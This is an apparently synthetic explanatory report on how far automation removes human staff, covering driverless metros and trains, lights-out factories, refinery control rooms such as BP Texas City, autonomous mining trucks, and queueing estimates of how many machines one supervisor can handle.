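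The wage bill may fall by less than the number of staff, because some metros pay the remaining staff more. If a line cuts its staff by 30% and raises average pay by 10%, its wage bill falls by only 23%. Seven metros reported that lines capable of unattended running cost more to build. Two of them estimated the return on the investment at 10 to 15% a year. With equal savings each year over a thirty-year life, the investment would pay for itself in about nine and a half years at 10% and six and a half years at 15%. This is consistent with UITP's estimate for conversions, but two metros' own estimates are weak evidence.

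Automatic lines ran as many as 42 trains an hour, or one every 86 seconds. They also seemed more reliable, though Cohen and colleagues had limited data on this. Many automatic lines are new, and new trains and signals would probably break down less often even with drivers.

Trains on GoA4 lines have no driver and can run unattended, but the same research group found that some metros put an attendant on every train for other reasons, such as customer service. Community of Metros' *Research* calls this "Attended GoA4".

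### How much track is fully automatic

| Date | Fully automatic metro | Share of all metro length | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 789 km | 6% | UITP |
| End of 2018 | 1,026 km | 7% | UITP |
| End of 2020 | Over 1,350 km | 8% | UITP |
| 2023 | 1,686 km | 9% | UITP and Roland Berger |
| End of 2023 | 2,279 km | 11% | UITP |

The 2020 figure comes from UITP's *Automated metros*, and the highest comes from UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). Rolling Stock World reported that UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger counted 1,686 km for the same year, almost 600 km less.

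The two counts for 2023 almost certainly differ in what they include. If 1,686 km was 9% of the world's metros, the total was about 18,700 km, but UITP's other count is 20,453 km. The larger count includes monorails, people movers and some light rail, many of which are automatic. An earlier cut-off date could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, because automatic metros grew by only about 980 km in the three years to the end of 2023.

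*Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP's international subsidiary, RATP Dev, gives a more recent figure of "over 2,300 km", but the figure comes from a trade magazine's analysis from February 2024. The study's regional figures for 2025 add up to about 2,375 km, only 100 km more than UITP counted two years earlier. Yet Riyadh alone has since opened 176 km of automatic metro, according to Railway PRO's *Study*, so the difference between the two totals is not a reliable measure of growth.

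In 2016 UITP forecast that the world would have 2,200 km of automated metro lines by 2025, according to Intelligent Transport's *Automated metros experience surge in global growth*. By UITP's broader count, the world's metros had passed that length by 2023, but by its narrower count they were still more than 500 km short that year. UITP's 2018 report was much more optimistic. It forecast that automated length would triple to about 3,100 km by 2023, but even the broader count fell about 800 km short.

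Fully automated lines made up only about 31% of the metro length added worldwide between 2020 and 2023, although industry reports now describe full automation as the standard choice for new lines. The 11% share overstates how much of the world's metro runs unattended, because UITP's 2018 definition includes lines designed to run without staff on board, even if they run with staff.

### Why monopolies automated

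Most metros are public monopolies, so no rival could take their passengers by running the same line without drivers. Their managers had other reasons to automate, and more frequent service was probably the most important.

Suppose a line has to carry 6,000 passengers an hour in each direction. It can run ten trains an hour with 600 people each, or twenty with 300. Running twenty cuts the average wait from three minutes to a minute and a half, and the platforms can be half as long. It would normally take about twice as many drivers, so the extra trains cost much less to run if they are driverless. Controllers can also add more trains at short notice when a concert ends or a storm closes the roads. On a crowded old line, running trains closer together can postpone the need for a new tunnel.

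Metro companies also want to depend less on drivers. Metro Rail Today reported that Jean Castex, when he headed RATP, proposed fully automating Paris lines 7 and 8 partly because drivers were hard to recruit. Driverless trains can also run during strikes, as those on lines 1 and 14 did in December 2019, when French transport strikes closed most of the Paris metro.

RATP Dev, which operates automatic metros and so has an interest in promoting them, also cites energy savings of 15 to 20%. Railway PRO reports a 15% reduction on line 4.

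Metros compete with cars for passengers, and manufacturers compete to sell them automatic trains. But a metro that keeps its drivers doesn't go out of business, so it can wait thirty years for its trains to wear out before converting, and many have.

### Why main lines still have drivers

A metro has its track to itself, while a main line may cross thousands of roads, run through unfenced country and carry several companies' passenger and freight trains. Platform doors and sensors that are affordable on a 25-kilometre metro line would cost far too much over thousands of kilometres, particularly where only a few trains run each day.

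Better cameras would solve only part of the problem. A freight train travelling at 80 km/h and slowing by 0.2 metres per second every second needs about 1,200 metres to stop. If a car stalls on a crossing 500 metres ahead, neither a driver nor a computer can stop in time. The crew can sound the horn, brake, help afterward, and inspect a damaged train many kilometres from the nearest mechanic.

In the United States, the dispute is over whether a freight train needs a second crew member, not yet over removing the driver. Crews shrank from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineer drives, while the conductor manages the train, talks to dispatchers and handles unusual problems such as mechanical faults.

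The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began considering a minimum crew size after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, killing 47 people. The FRA proposed a two-person rule in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019, saying that its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. A court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the FRA issued a new rule in April 2024.

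The rule requires two people by default but allows one in some cases. Smaller railroads can continue existing one-person operations, or start new ones without hazardous materials, if they notify the FRA and follow certain safety rules. The largest railroads need approval, for which they must submit a risk assessment and show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. This is a stricter test than the FAA set for two-pilot jets.

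The largest railroads asked the Trump administration to repeal the two-person crew rule, arguing that hundreds of smaller railroads already used one-person crews successfully (FreightWaves, *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*). The administration defended the rule in court, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld it two to one. The judges asked whether the FRA had acted lawfully and reasonably, a standard that gives an agency wide latitude, so their decision doesn't establish that two-person crews are safer. In September the industry asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

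The rule doesn't cover trains that someone drives by remote control from outside the cab. In November 2026 Congressman Tim Kennedy announced a bill to ban such trains from main lines and require a certified engineer in the lead locomotive (BTPM's *Kennedy introduces bill to ban use of remote-controlled locomotives* (2026)). Like the old agreement on firemen, these measures bind railroads but not the trucking companies that compete with them.

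### Rio Tinto's trains in Western Australia

The mining company Rio Tinto runs the main exception, a network called AutoHaul that carries iron ore through the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. A loaded train first ran on it without a driver in July 2018, and within months the driverless trains had covered more than a million kilometres. Rio Tinto describes AutoHaul as the first automated heavy-haul, long-distance railway.

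Rio Tinto owns the mines as well as the trains, so it didn't have to persuade other railways to change their equipment. The network links 16 mines to four port terminals with more than 1,700 kilometres of track. Few people live nearby, but the railway crosses roads, so Rio Tinto upgraded every public crossing and fitted it with cameras. The locomotives also carry cameras, which staff monitor from an operations centre in Perth.

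Rio Tinto's AutoHaul programme cost $940 million, or about $550,000 per kilometre of track. A round trip averages 800 kilometres and takes about 40 hours, including loading and unloading, so a train with one driver at a time would need at least four twelve-hour shifts. Each change of driver in the desert also means taking one person to the train and another home. Unlike a metro, Rio Tinto competes with other companies, so it had a commercial reason to cut these labour and transport costs. It said it expected no redundancies from AutoHaul in 2019, but made no promise about later years.

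## Factories and process plants: who stays to handle disturbances

A driverless train with a fault can usually wait on the track until someone reaches it. Many factory machines can also wait, sometimes overnight, so their owners can leave them unattended. A refinery is harder to leave unattended because its contents stay hot, pressurised and flammable after something fails. Machines have done most of the routine work in both factories and refineries for decades, so the number of people who remain depends mainly on what can go wrong and how soon someone has to deal with it.

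### Running a factory with the lights off

A lights-out factory makes goods with nobody on the production floor. The term usually describes one department or night shift, not a whole company, and this way of working is best suited to machining metal parts.

Suppose a machine tool cuts a part in six minutes. To run through an eight-hour night, it needs 80 blanks within reach of a loading robot and room for 80 finished parts. If a cutting tool lasts for 20 parts, the machine needs four, along with sensors that detect a worn or broken tool and a mechanism that changes it. The blanks must also be nearly identical, because one that sits crookedly in its clamp can break the tool. The day crew fills the racks, replaces worn tools and repairs whatever stopped overnight.

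Stoppages limit how much of a factory can run unattended. Suppose each machine has a 95% chance of getting through the night without help. If ten machines work independently, one will stop every other night on average, and the rest will carry on. If the ten form a line with no stock between them, any stoppage halts them all, and the line gets through only 60% of nights (0.95¹⁰). A line of thirty machines gets through only 21%.

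FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, is the best-known example. In the early 1980s it ran a machining department near Mount Fuji at night with one person watching from a control room, while people assembled the products by day. The company later said that robots at one of its plants were building about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. Since 30 days is a maximum, we can't tell from it how long the plant typically ran before someone had to step in. FANUC still needed people to maintain the equipment.

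Chinese manufacturers have made similar claims about "dark factories". In 2024 the phone maker Xiaomi opened a plant in Beijing that it says can make 10 million phones a year and runs round the clock, with key production steps fully automated. Technicians still maintain the lines. To judge whether the plant really runs unattended, an outsider would need to know how often they have to intervene, and its capacity doesn't show that.

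### General Motors and Tesla

Car assembly is much harder to run unattended than machining, because it uses thousands of different parts, many of them flexible. General Motors (GM) spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s, partly to catch up with Japanese competitors. At its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985, robots sometimes painted each other instead of the cars. In 1992 GM closed an axle plant in Saginaw, Michigan, that it had built to showcase production with very few people.

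Meanwhile, GM and Toyota ran a joint factory in Fremont, California, with much less new automation and many of the workers from the GM plant previously on the site. It needed substantially fewer hours of labour per car than GM's other factories. The comparison shows that GM could have made large gains without robots. It doesn't prove that robots made the other plants worse, because Toyota's managers had also changed how people worked at Fremont.

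Tesla later bought the Fremont factory and tried to automate much of the production of its Model 3. One robot was supposed to place fibreglass mats on battery packs but kept failing to pick them up. Tesla eventually found that the cars didn't need the mats. It also tore out a complicated network of parts conveyors. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the excessive automation his own mistake and added, "Humans are underrated." Tesla reached its target of 5,000 Model 3s a week that June, helped by an extra assembly line in a tent, where workers did much of the assembly by hand.

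GM's and Tesla's assembly plants never ran unattended, and both companies kept thousands of workers. Musk's admission is more credible than most company statements about automation because it was embarrassing. Competition gave GM a strong motive to automate, but GM couldn't get the equipment to work.

### From panel boards to consoles

Refineries and chemical plants have much less trouble with awkward parts, because their materials flow through pipes. They automate routine adjustments with control loops. For example, a controller that keeps a tank half full by adjusting its outlet valve might follow this rule:

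*valve opening* = 40% + 2 × (*level* − 50%)

If the level rises to 55%, the outlet valve opens to 50% and lets more liquid out. A large refinery has thousands of control loops like this one.

Until the 1970s, operators generally watched the loops on panel boards near each unit. In 1975 manufacturers began selling distributed control systems (DCS), networked computers that show readings from many units on screens in one control room. This divided the operators into two groups. Console operators, also called board operators, watch the screens and change settings. Field operators go outside to inspect equipment, open valves by hand and check whether an alarm is real.

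With the screens in one room, a company could assign several units to one console operator. It could also build bigger units, since a larger tank doesn't necessarily need more people to watch it. The number of refineries in the United States fell from 301 in 1982 to 135 in 2019, while total capacity rose slightly.

The crew on duty can be very small. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, describe a British gas plant that kept three operators on duty at all times. The plant needed 20 people to fill those posts, although their rota also included some weeks of daytime maintenance. At a chemical site, ten people covered two posts and often worked 12-hour shifts when colleagues were ill or on holiday.

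A DCS also made alarms much cheaper to add, because engineers could create them in software instead of wiring a separate lamp for each one on a panel. At the gas plant, each vessel had three high-level and three low-level alarms. Operators had asked for some of the extra alarms after they missed one and the plant nearly shut itself down. A plant with 50 such vessels would have 300 level alarms, and a single fault could set off many of them at once. Staff told Brabazon and Conlin that nobody they had consulted could offer a practical solution.

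Industry guidance commonly defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. In the last eleven minutes before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took ten seconds to read and acknowledge, and the operators split them evenly, each had about 23 minutes of work, not counting time to find the cause.

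### Testing whether a crew is too small

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned Brabazon and Conlin's work because chemical companies were cutting their operating crews. Brabazon and Conlin found that accident reports often mentioned overloaded operators but rarely listed the number of staff as a cause, and they suspected that investigators had taken crew sizes as given. Some experimental evidence, mainly from nuclear control room simulators, suggested that a crew would lose control of a plant if it were small enough.

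The method tests a proposed crew against specific emergencies. Control room operators talk through a scenario and answer yes-or-no questions about whether the crew could detect the problem, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state in time. The questions are arranged in eight decision trees, the first three on detection and the other five on diagnosis and recovery. The crew fails if it cannot do one of these things in time and has no reliable backup.

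For a gas leak at the gas plant on a weekday, the assessment went roughly like this:

1. The crew had less than 30 minutes before the leak got out of control.
2. Someone was always in the control room, and the console operator was never away from the screens for more than three minutes. If the operator missed the alarms, the plant would trip, meaning that it would shut itself down safely. Two out of three sensors had to agree before it tripped, so one faulty sensor could not disable the protection.
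3. The operator could telephone for help. If the telephone failed, there were a radio, an intercom and a pager.
4. With the help of the other two operators, who might be outside, the console operator could shut the plant down in under 30 minutes.
5. The operator would have to call site security, but security would alert the emergency services and neighbouring plants.

The crew passed this scenario and fourteen others, but the margin may have been thinner than the result suggests. One operator recalled that during a real leak, it had taken five to ten minutes to rule out a false alarm from the gas detectors. If the console operator were away for three minutes and the check took ten, the crew would have at most 17 minutes to shut down the plant. The operators also said they had held no dry runs to test whether they could recover in time.

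The crew at the chemical site failed Brabazon and Conlin's test of what would happen if toxic gas leaked from a pipe joint. At night one operator watched the screens, worked on the plant and loaded tankers a few minutes up the road. That operator would have to discover the leak in person and might be overcome by the gas with nobody there to notice. The control room had no emergency stop, and someone had to close the isolation valves by hand out on the plant. The company had installed a distributed control system within the previous year, with automatic trips on every tank, but the company still depended on one person to handle a leak.

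A company that fails the test may not have to hire anyone. The suggested remedies included an emergency stop in the control room and an alarm that would alert security if the operator stopped responding. The company could also consider automatic isolation valves, cameras, or copying the screens to a nearby control room that always had staff.

The method also rates matters such as training and fatigue on descriptive scales called ladders. The lowest rung of the training ladder is informal teaching by colleagues, and higher rungs include regular practice for major emergencies. The ladders matter because a crew may have enough people to handle a scenario but not know how.

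The trials covered only a sample of scenarios and didn't test whether crews that passed went on to have fewer accidents. The result also depends on choosing the right scenarios and estimating times honestly. But to use the method, a company has to name the people who would respond and work out whether they could get there, which it wouldn't have to do if it only compared total headcount. HSE's *Human factors* web page lists the method as essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004) extended it to automated plants.

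### One console operator at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting part of a unit that made gasoline ingredients. They overfilled a distillation tower, and flammable liquid and vapour escaped from a vent stack, forming a cloud that exploded. The explosion killed fifteen people and injured about 180.

One console operator was responsible for the unit and two other units. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), BP had estimated that running all three in steady conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. If each unit took a third of that time and a startup doubled the work on one, the total would be 14 hours. Like the average workload figures that the pilots' union criticised, BP's estimate left out the busiest periods.

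BP and Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had years of warning about the console:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Amoco compared its staffing with that of other refineries. It estimated that an 18% cut at Texas City and another refinery would save $22–33 million. |
| 1996 | In a staffing assessment, workers said that a minimum crew could not handle upsets like those the refinery had already had. |
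| 1999 | BP merged two console posts into one. Its own review recommended a second console operator for startups and shutdowns. |
| 2000 | The local union complained that staffing was unsafe and that overtime was causing fatigue. |
| 2001 | BP added a third unit to the console. Another review called for two operators at startups. |
| 2004 | A supervisor told managers that the console needed two operators, particularly during upsets. |

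Competition affected control-room staffing through benchmarking. By comparing refineries, an executive could see how much Amoco would save by matching those with fewer staff. But those savings assumed crews sized for normal operation, with nobody spare to cover absences or emergency shutdowns. Merritt (2007), who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, testified that budget pressure had also cut training positions by nearly 75%.

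Lean staffing also led to long hours. The console operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, sleeping five to six hours a night. The day supervisor left the refinery at 10:47 that morning because of a family emergency, and nobody who knew the unit took over.

The operator could have discovered the problem by subtracting the flow out of the tower from the flow in. Liquid was entering at 20,000 barrels a day, and the outlet valve was closed. In three hours that added 2,500 barrels to a tower that could hold about 3,700. A faulty meter showed some liquid leaving, but at no more than 4,700 barrels a day, so even by that reading the tower was gaining more than 600 barrels an hour. However, the DCS showed the two flows on different screens and didn't calculate the difference. After the Milford Haven explosion, where the control system had the same fault, British investigators had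 recommended displaying that calculation.

The level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower. Shortly before the explosion it showed about 8 feet and falling, when the liquid had reached 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The main high-level alarm had been on throughout the startup, but operators expected that because they routinely filled the tower above the range of the gauge. Over the 19 startups since April 2000, the tower's high-level alarm had been active for more than 50 hours.

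The level in the tower often swung violently during startups, and running too low could damage the furnace, so operators had learned to overfill the tower and often switched its outlet valve to manual control. If the valve had been in automatic with a target of 50%, the control loop should have opened it and drained the tower, because even the faulty gauge never showed less than 78%. The automatic control was good enough for normal running but not for startups, so people took over for the most dangerous part of the job, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

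BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) gives a different account of the staffing, saying that the unit had a "larger than normal operating contingent" with experienced and trained operators. BP's investigators blamed poor supervision and a failure to follow the startup procedure, along with weaknesses in the equipment and the placement of temporary offices too close to the unit. When the CSB published its findings, BP accepted responsibility for the accident but expressed "strong disagreement" with many of them, according to EHS Today's *BP, OSHA Respond to Texas City Report* (2007).

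Even with a large crew, the unit could have been short of people where they were needed. The lead operator had console experience but was working outside, organising contractors and training two new operators. Two other people who knew the console were at another unit. Following the procedure would probably have prevented the explosion, as BP said, but the CSB found that operators had departed from it in nearly every earlier startup and that managers had not corrected them.

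A second console operator might not have prevented the accident, since both operators would have seen the same false level. But someone with only the startup to watch would have had a much better chance of noticing that nothing was leaving the tower. Adding an operator for startups would also have been cheap. If each of the 19 startups took two shifts, BP would have needed about eight extra shifts a year, costing less than $4,000 before overtime at the $80,000 salary used in the earlier example. Covering unexpected upsets would have cost far more, because someone has to be available all the time.

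### Plants that need nobody at the console

Newer control software can make some of the adjustments that operators still make by hand. In 2022 a system built by Yokogawa, a Japanese DCS manufacturer, controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. It had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) on a simulator. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that it had installed similar software at a Saudi Aramco gas plant. Both reports come from the company and cover parts of plants that still had operators. They show that the software can handle routine control for weeks, but not that operators could safely leave the control room.

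Some simpler process plants run with nobody on site for much of the time. Industrial gas companies operate many of their air-separation plants, which make oxygen and nitrogen, from remote centres. Such a plant has one main raw material, air, and can usually shut itself down if something fails. Customers can draw on stored liquefied gas until a technician arrives, so repairs to a plant that breaks down at night can often wait until morning.

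## Haul trucks and remote supervision: how many machines one person can watch

Open-pit mines have two of the advantages that let a gas plant run with nobody on site. The mining company controls who comes in, and most machines can safely stop when something goes wrong. This has let companies take the drivers out of haul trucks, which carry ore and waste rock away from the excavators, and supervise the trucks from a remote operations centre. The labour saved depends largely on how many trucks one person can supervise.

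### A driverless truck's shift

At Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi iron ore mine in Western Australia, more than 50 driverless trucks carry loads of up to 300 tonnes, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. The control system sends an empty truck to an excavator along a predefined course, which the truck follows by satellite positioning. Once loaded, the truck drives to a crusher or dump, tips out the rock and gets its next assignment. With no driver to take meal breaks or change shifts, it stops mainly for fuel and maintenance.

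The trucks work inside a gated zone. Anyone driving into it needs a high-accuracy GPS unit, and a controller first confirms by radio that the vehicle appears in the system. The software then draws a virtual bubble around the vehicle, and the trucks slow down or stop to keep clear of it. A screen in the vehicle's cabin shows "permission lines", which mark the stretch of road each truck is about to use. The zone serves roughly the same purpose as the fences and signals on a driverless metro, except that people can still drive in it. The mine's few manually driven trucks work in a separate area.

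Each truck also has lasers and radar at the front and rear to detect obstacles that don't appear in the system. If a rock falls off one truck, the next one stops before reaching it. The sensors also cause false alarms, and the BBC's reporter saw a couple of trucks stop because of a rough road. When a truck stops, someone has to find out why. A controller may be able to clear it to continue, but if there is a real rock, someone at the mine has to move it.

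The controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, in a centre where staff also oversee Rio Tinto's driverless AutoHaul trains and nearly 40 driverless drills.

Converting a working mine to driverless trucks requires changes to its infrastructure. Freeport-McMoRan began converting its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona in 2023 and had all 33 driverless trucks running by August 2025. Pitts reports in the trade press that the company also built a command centre, upgraded its communications network, widened roads and set up an isolated zone for the trucks.

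### From the Pilbara to China

Komatsu began selling its driverless haulage system in 2008, and Rio Tinto started using driverless trucks in the Pilbara in the late 2000s. In 2011 Rio Tinto agreed to buy 150 more from Komatsu over four years. In 2012 Fortescue, another Pilbara iron ore company, became the first to use a rival system on a commercial scale, according to its supplier, Caterpillar (2026). BHP began testing six Caterpillar trucks at its Jimblebar mine in 2013. By about 2015, two of Rio Tinto's mines were moving all their ore with driverless trucks, according to the trade report *Two Aussie mines start moving all their iron ore with driverless trucks*.

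That report quotes a market commentator who thought Australian producers needed the technology to stay ahead of foreign competitors. The three companies also compete to supply the same steelmakers, and they adopted driverless trucks within about five years of each other. This fits the idea that competition sped up adoption, but each company would have wanted the savings anyway.

Most of the recent growth has been in China. The data company GlobalData publishes the most widely quoted counts, which appear in Mining Technology, S&P Global (2023) and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

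| Date | World | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 769 | 561 | Not given |
| May 2022 | 1,068 | 706 | 69 |
| May 2023 | Nearly 1,600 | 975 | Not given |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 927 | 562 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 1,024 | 2,090 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | Not given | 3,843 |

The world total more than doubled between May 2023 and July 2025, mainly because of growth in China. Chinese mines accounted for 87% of the increase in the year to July 2025 and 95% in the year after. Outside China, the fleet grew by 15% and then 6% in those two years. In 2025 GlobalData predicted close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, but the count passed that number within a year.

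The totals include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the necessary equipment but may still carry a driver. Mining Technology describes the 3,832 trucks as "in operation", but GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector 2025 Industry Research* (2025), which announced the underlying study, says some were only autonomous-ready, so the figure is an upper limit on the number running without drivers. Australia's total fell by 48 between 2023 and 2024, probably because GlobalData revised its data, since Australian mines were still adding driverless trucks. Another count of Australian machines for the same month gives 1,173 instead of 1,024 because it includes drills.

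Manufacturers' totals also measure different things. Komatsu says it has commissioned 1,000 of its largest driverless trucks, while the Chinese company EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000 trucks of various makes. Tonly, another Chinese manufacturer, has a contract for 800. Skillings, a mining trade publication, warns against comparing or adding these numbers. Many of the Chinese trucks are also smaller, carrying about 90 tonnes, less than a third as much as one of Rio Tinto's.

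The number of driverless trucks also makes the technology look more common than it is. GlobalData estimated that driverless and autonomous-ready machines made up 4.2% of the world's mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders. In Australia, they made up "well over 10%" of haul trucks. Most haul trucks still have drivers, about 18 years after driverless ones were first sold commercially.

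### Hours, costs and drivers

Rio Tinto estimated that in 2018 each driverless truck ran about 700 hours more than a conventional one, or nearly two extra hours a day, at about 15% lower cost. The head of its Pilbara mines later told the BBC that automation had raised productivity by about 15%. Driverless trucks don't stop for breaks or shift changes, which could plausibly account for the extra hours. These are the company's own estimates, and it won't disclose what it has spent on automation, which outside observers put at several billion dollars. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can calculate *K*, the yearly cost of the equipment, or tell how good an investment automation was.

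The labour saving is easier to estimate. Rio Tinto has about one controller for every 25 driverless trucks. If each round-the-clock post takes 4.2 people, as in the earlier example, 25 trucks would need 105 drivers, while the controller's post needs about four people. The company has to add field staff and technicians, but probably far fewer than a hundred. As a rough check, 217 of Bagdad's drivers had moved to other jobs by mid-September 2025, or between six and seven for each driverless truck.

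Rio Tinto says nobody has lost a job because of automation. Some of its drivers became controllers in Perth, some learned to operate excavators or bulldozers, and others moved to mines that still needed truck drivers. A former driller who now directs drills from Perth told the BBC that she prefers working without the dust, the noise and the time away from her family. The trade writer Rollins reports that Bagdad's drivers moved into jobs such as operating shovels and supporting the driverless trucks. Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that Newmont acknowledged that some employees at its Boddington gold mine, also in Western Australia, left rather than retrain.

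These accounts come mostly from the employers, and none follows individual drivers for ten years, the way Feigenbaum and Gross followed telephone operators. They also leave out people who would have become drivers if the companies had kept hiring.

Mining companies can move drivers to other mines only while those mines still need them, and the Paris metro faces the same problem as it automates more lines. Shane Roulstone, who coordinates a union alliance in the Pilbara, praised some of Rio Tinto's safety policies but expected job losses eventually: "It is just the mathematics of it." The Mining and Automotive Skills Alliance, an Australian skills body, projects that the number of truck drivers will fall by more than 10% by 2028. This projection comes from outside the mining companies, but it doesn't measure how many drivers have lost their jobs.

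### Fan-out: a first estimate

Researchers who work on robots call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a formula that it credits to Olsen and Goodrich:

*fan-out* = (*neglect time* + *interaction time*) / *interaction time*

Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person takes to deal with it. If a truck runs for 20 minutes between calls and each call takes 2 minutes, the fan-out is 22/2, or 11, because ten trucks can run while one gets attention.

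One attendant could look after 11 trucks if they needed help in strict rotation. The attendant would spend two minutes on each truck and return to the first after 22 minutes, just as it needed help again. Ten trucks would always be running, and none would have to wait. But trucks stop at irregular times, so sometimes three stop in the same minute and at other times the attendant has nothing to do.

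### Machines waiting for one attendant

Industrial engineers call this problem machine interference, because one stopped machine delays help for another. They have long used a queueing model of it to decide, for example, how many looms to give one weaver. The model applies to anything that runs until it needs a person, including an AI agent waiting for approval.

In the simplest version, running times and call times are both random and follow an exponential distribution. For running times, this means a machine is equally likely to stop in the next minute whether it has just started or has been running for an hour. Suppose again that the averages are 20 minutes between calls and 2 minutes per call, with one attendant and *N* machines. Let *P*(*n*) be the share of the time that exactly *n* machines are stopped. Over a long period, the number stopped must rise from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as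 it falls back, which gives:

*P*(*n* + 1) = (*N* − *n*) × (2/20) × *P*(*n*)

With five machines, having one stopped is therefore 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 times as likely as having none stopped. Having two stopped is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 times as likely as having one stopped, and so on. Relative to having none stopped, the likelihoods of having zero through five stopped are 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.06, 0.012 and 0.0012, which add up to 1.773. The attendant is idle only when no machine is stopped, which is 1/1.773, or 56%, of the time.

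During the other 44%, the attendant completes a call every two minutes on average, which works out at 0.218 calls a minute overall. Each call is followed by an average of 20 minutes' running, so 0.218 × 20, or about 4.4, machines are running at any moment. The same calculation for larger groups gives these results:

| Machines | Attendant busy | Machines running | Average wait before help starts |
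|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 4.4 | 0.9 minutes |
| 10 | 79% | 7.9 | 3.5 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 8.4 | 4.3 minutes |
| 15 | 96% | 9.6 | 9.1 minutes |
| 20 | Over 99% | 10.0 | 18.1 minutes |

With 11 machines, the number fan-out suggests, only 8.4 are running on average instead of 10. Each added machine helps less than the last, because one attendant can never keep more than 10 running. Going from 10 machines to 20 keeps only about two more running, and the rest of the new ones wait in the queue.

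The best number of machines per person therefore depends on how much a stopped machine costs. Suppose a mine with ten trucks hires a second controller. If each controller looks after five trucks, an average of 8.7 will be running. If they share all ten, the average rises to 9.0, because neither sits idle while a truck waits for the other. That is slightly more than one truck above the average with a single controller. An hour of a 300-tonne truck's time is probably worth far more than an hour of a controller's wages, so a mine should usually employ enough controllers that they have time to spare.

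An average workload can hide this problem, as it can for flight crews and refinery operators. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, estimated that ten robots practising laboratory tasks would keep one person busy for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. But the study cautions that these averages set no upper limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long they would wait.

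### When every machine calls at once

In the queueing model, machines stop independently of one another, so the chance of ten running machines all stopping in the same minute is about 1 in 13 trillion. In practice, a radio failure, a storm or a faulty software update can stop all ten at once. The attendant would then take 18 minutes to reach the last machine, and the average wait would be 9 minutes instead of 3.5.

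The problem gets worse if the fault persists, because the machines soon stop again. If the average time between calls fell from 20 minutes to 4, one attendant could keep only about two of the ten machines running.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had this kind of failure on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service and had its cars pull over.

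Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so remote staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car's request separately may not be able to put those cars first.

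Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". It could instead have kept more remote staff on standby, but they would have had little to do on most days. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Reducing these requests shortens the queue, but it also means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often the remote staff were catching mistakes, which Waymo hasn't disclosed.

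### Spans in mines, experiments and robotaxis

Rio Tinto assigns one controller to 25 trucks, but that ratio doesn't measure how many trucks a person can handle well. It does imply that the trucks seldom need help. If calls take two minutes and the controller is to be busy no more than half the time, each truck has to run for more than an hour and a half between calls. Robin Burgess-Limerick, a University of Queensland professor who has analysed incidents with driverless mining equipment, warned that controllers' workloads can become overwhelming. He also thinks the screens they rely on could be much better designed.

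The numbers are smaller for drills. One Rio Tinto controller can plan work for up to eight drills from a single console, and Pitts reports that one operator can supervise up to three rigs with equipment from the Swedish manufacturer Sandvik. The difference between eight and three may come from the job as much as the technology, since planning where a drill should go next takes less attention than watching it work.

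Experiments with robots have mostly found spans of around ten or fewer:

- In tests of people directing simulated robots in a search, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes these tests but found no such plateau in some of its own tasks, where people controlled large swarms.
- Other work on robot swarms found that one person could command between eight and twelve, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*.
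- In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 1.66, which rose to 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself. By the fan-out formula, the better robot still needed a person's attention about 43% of the time.
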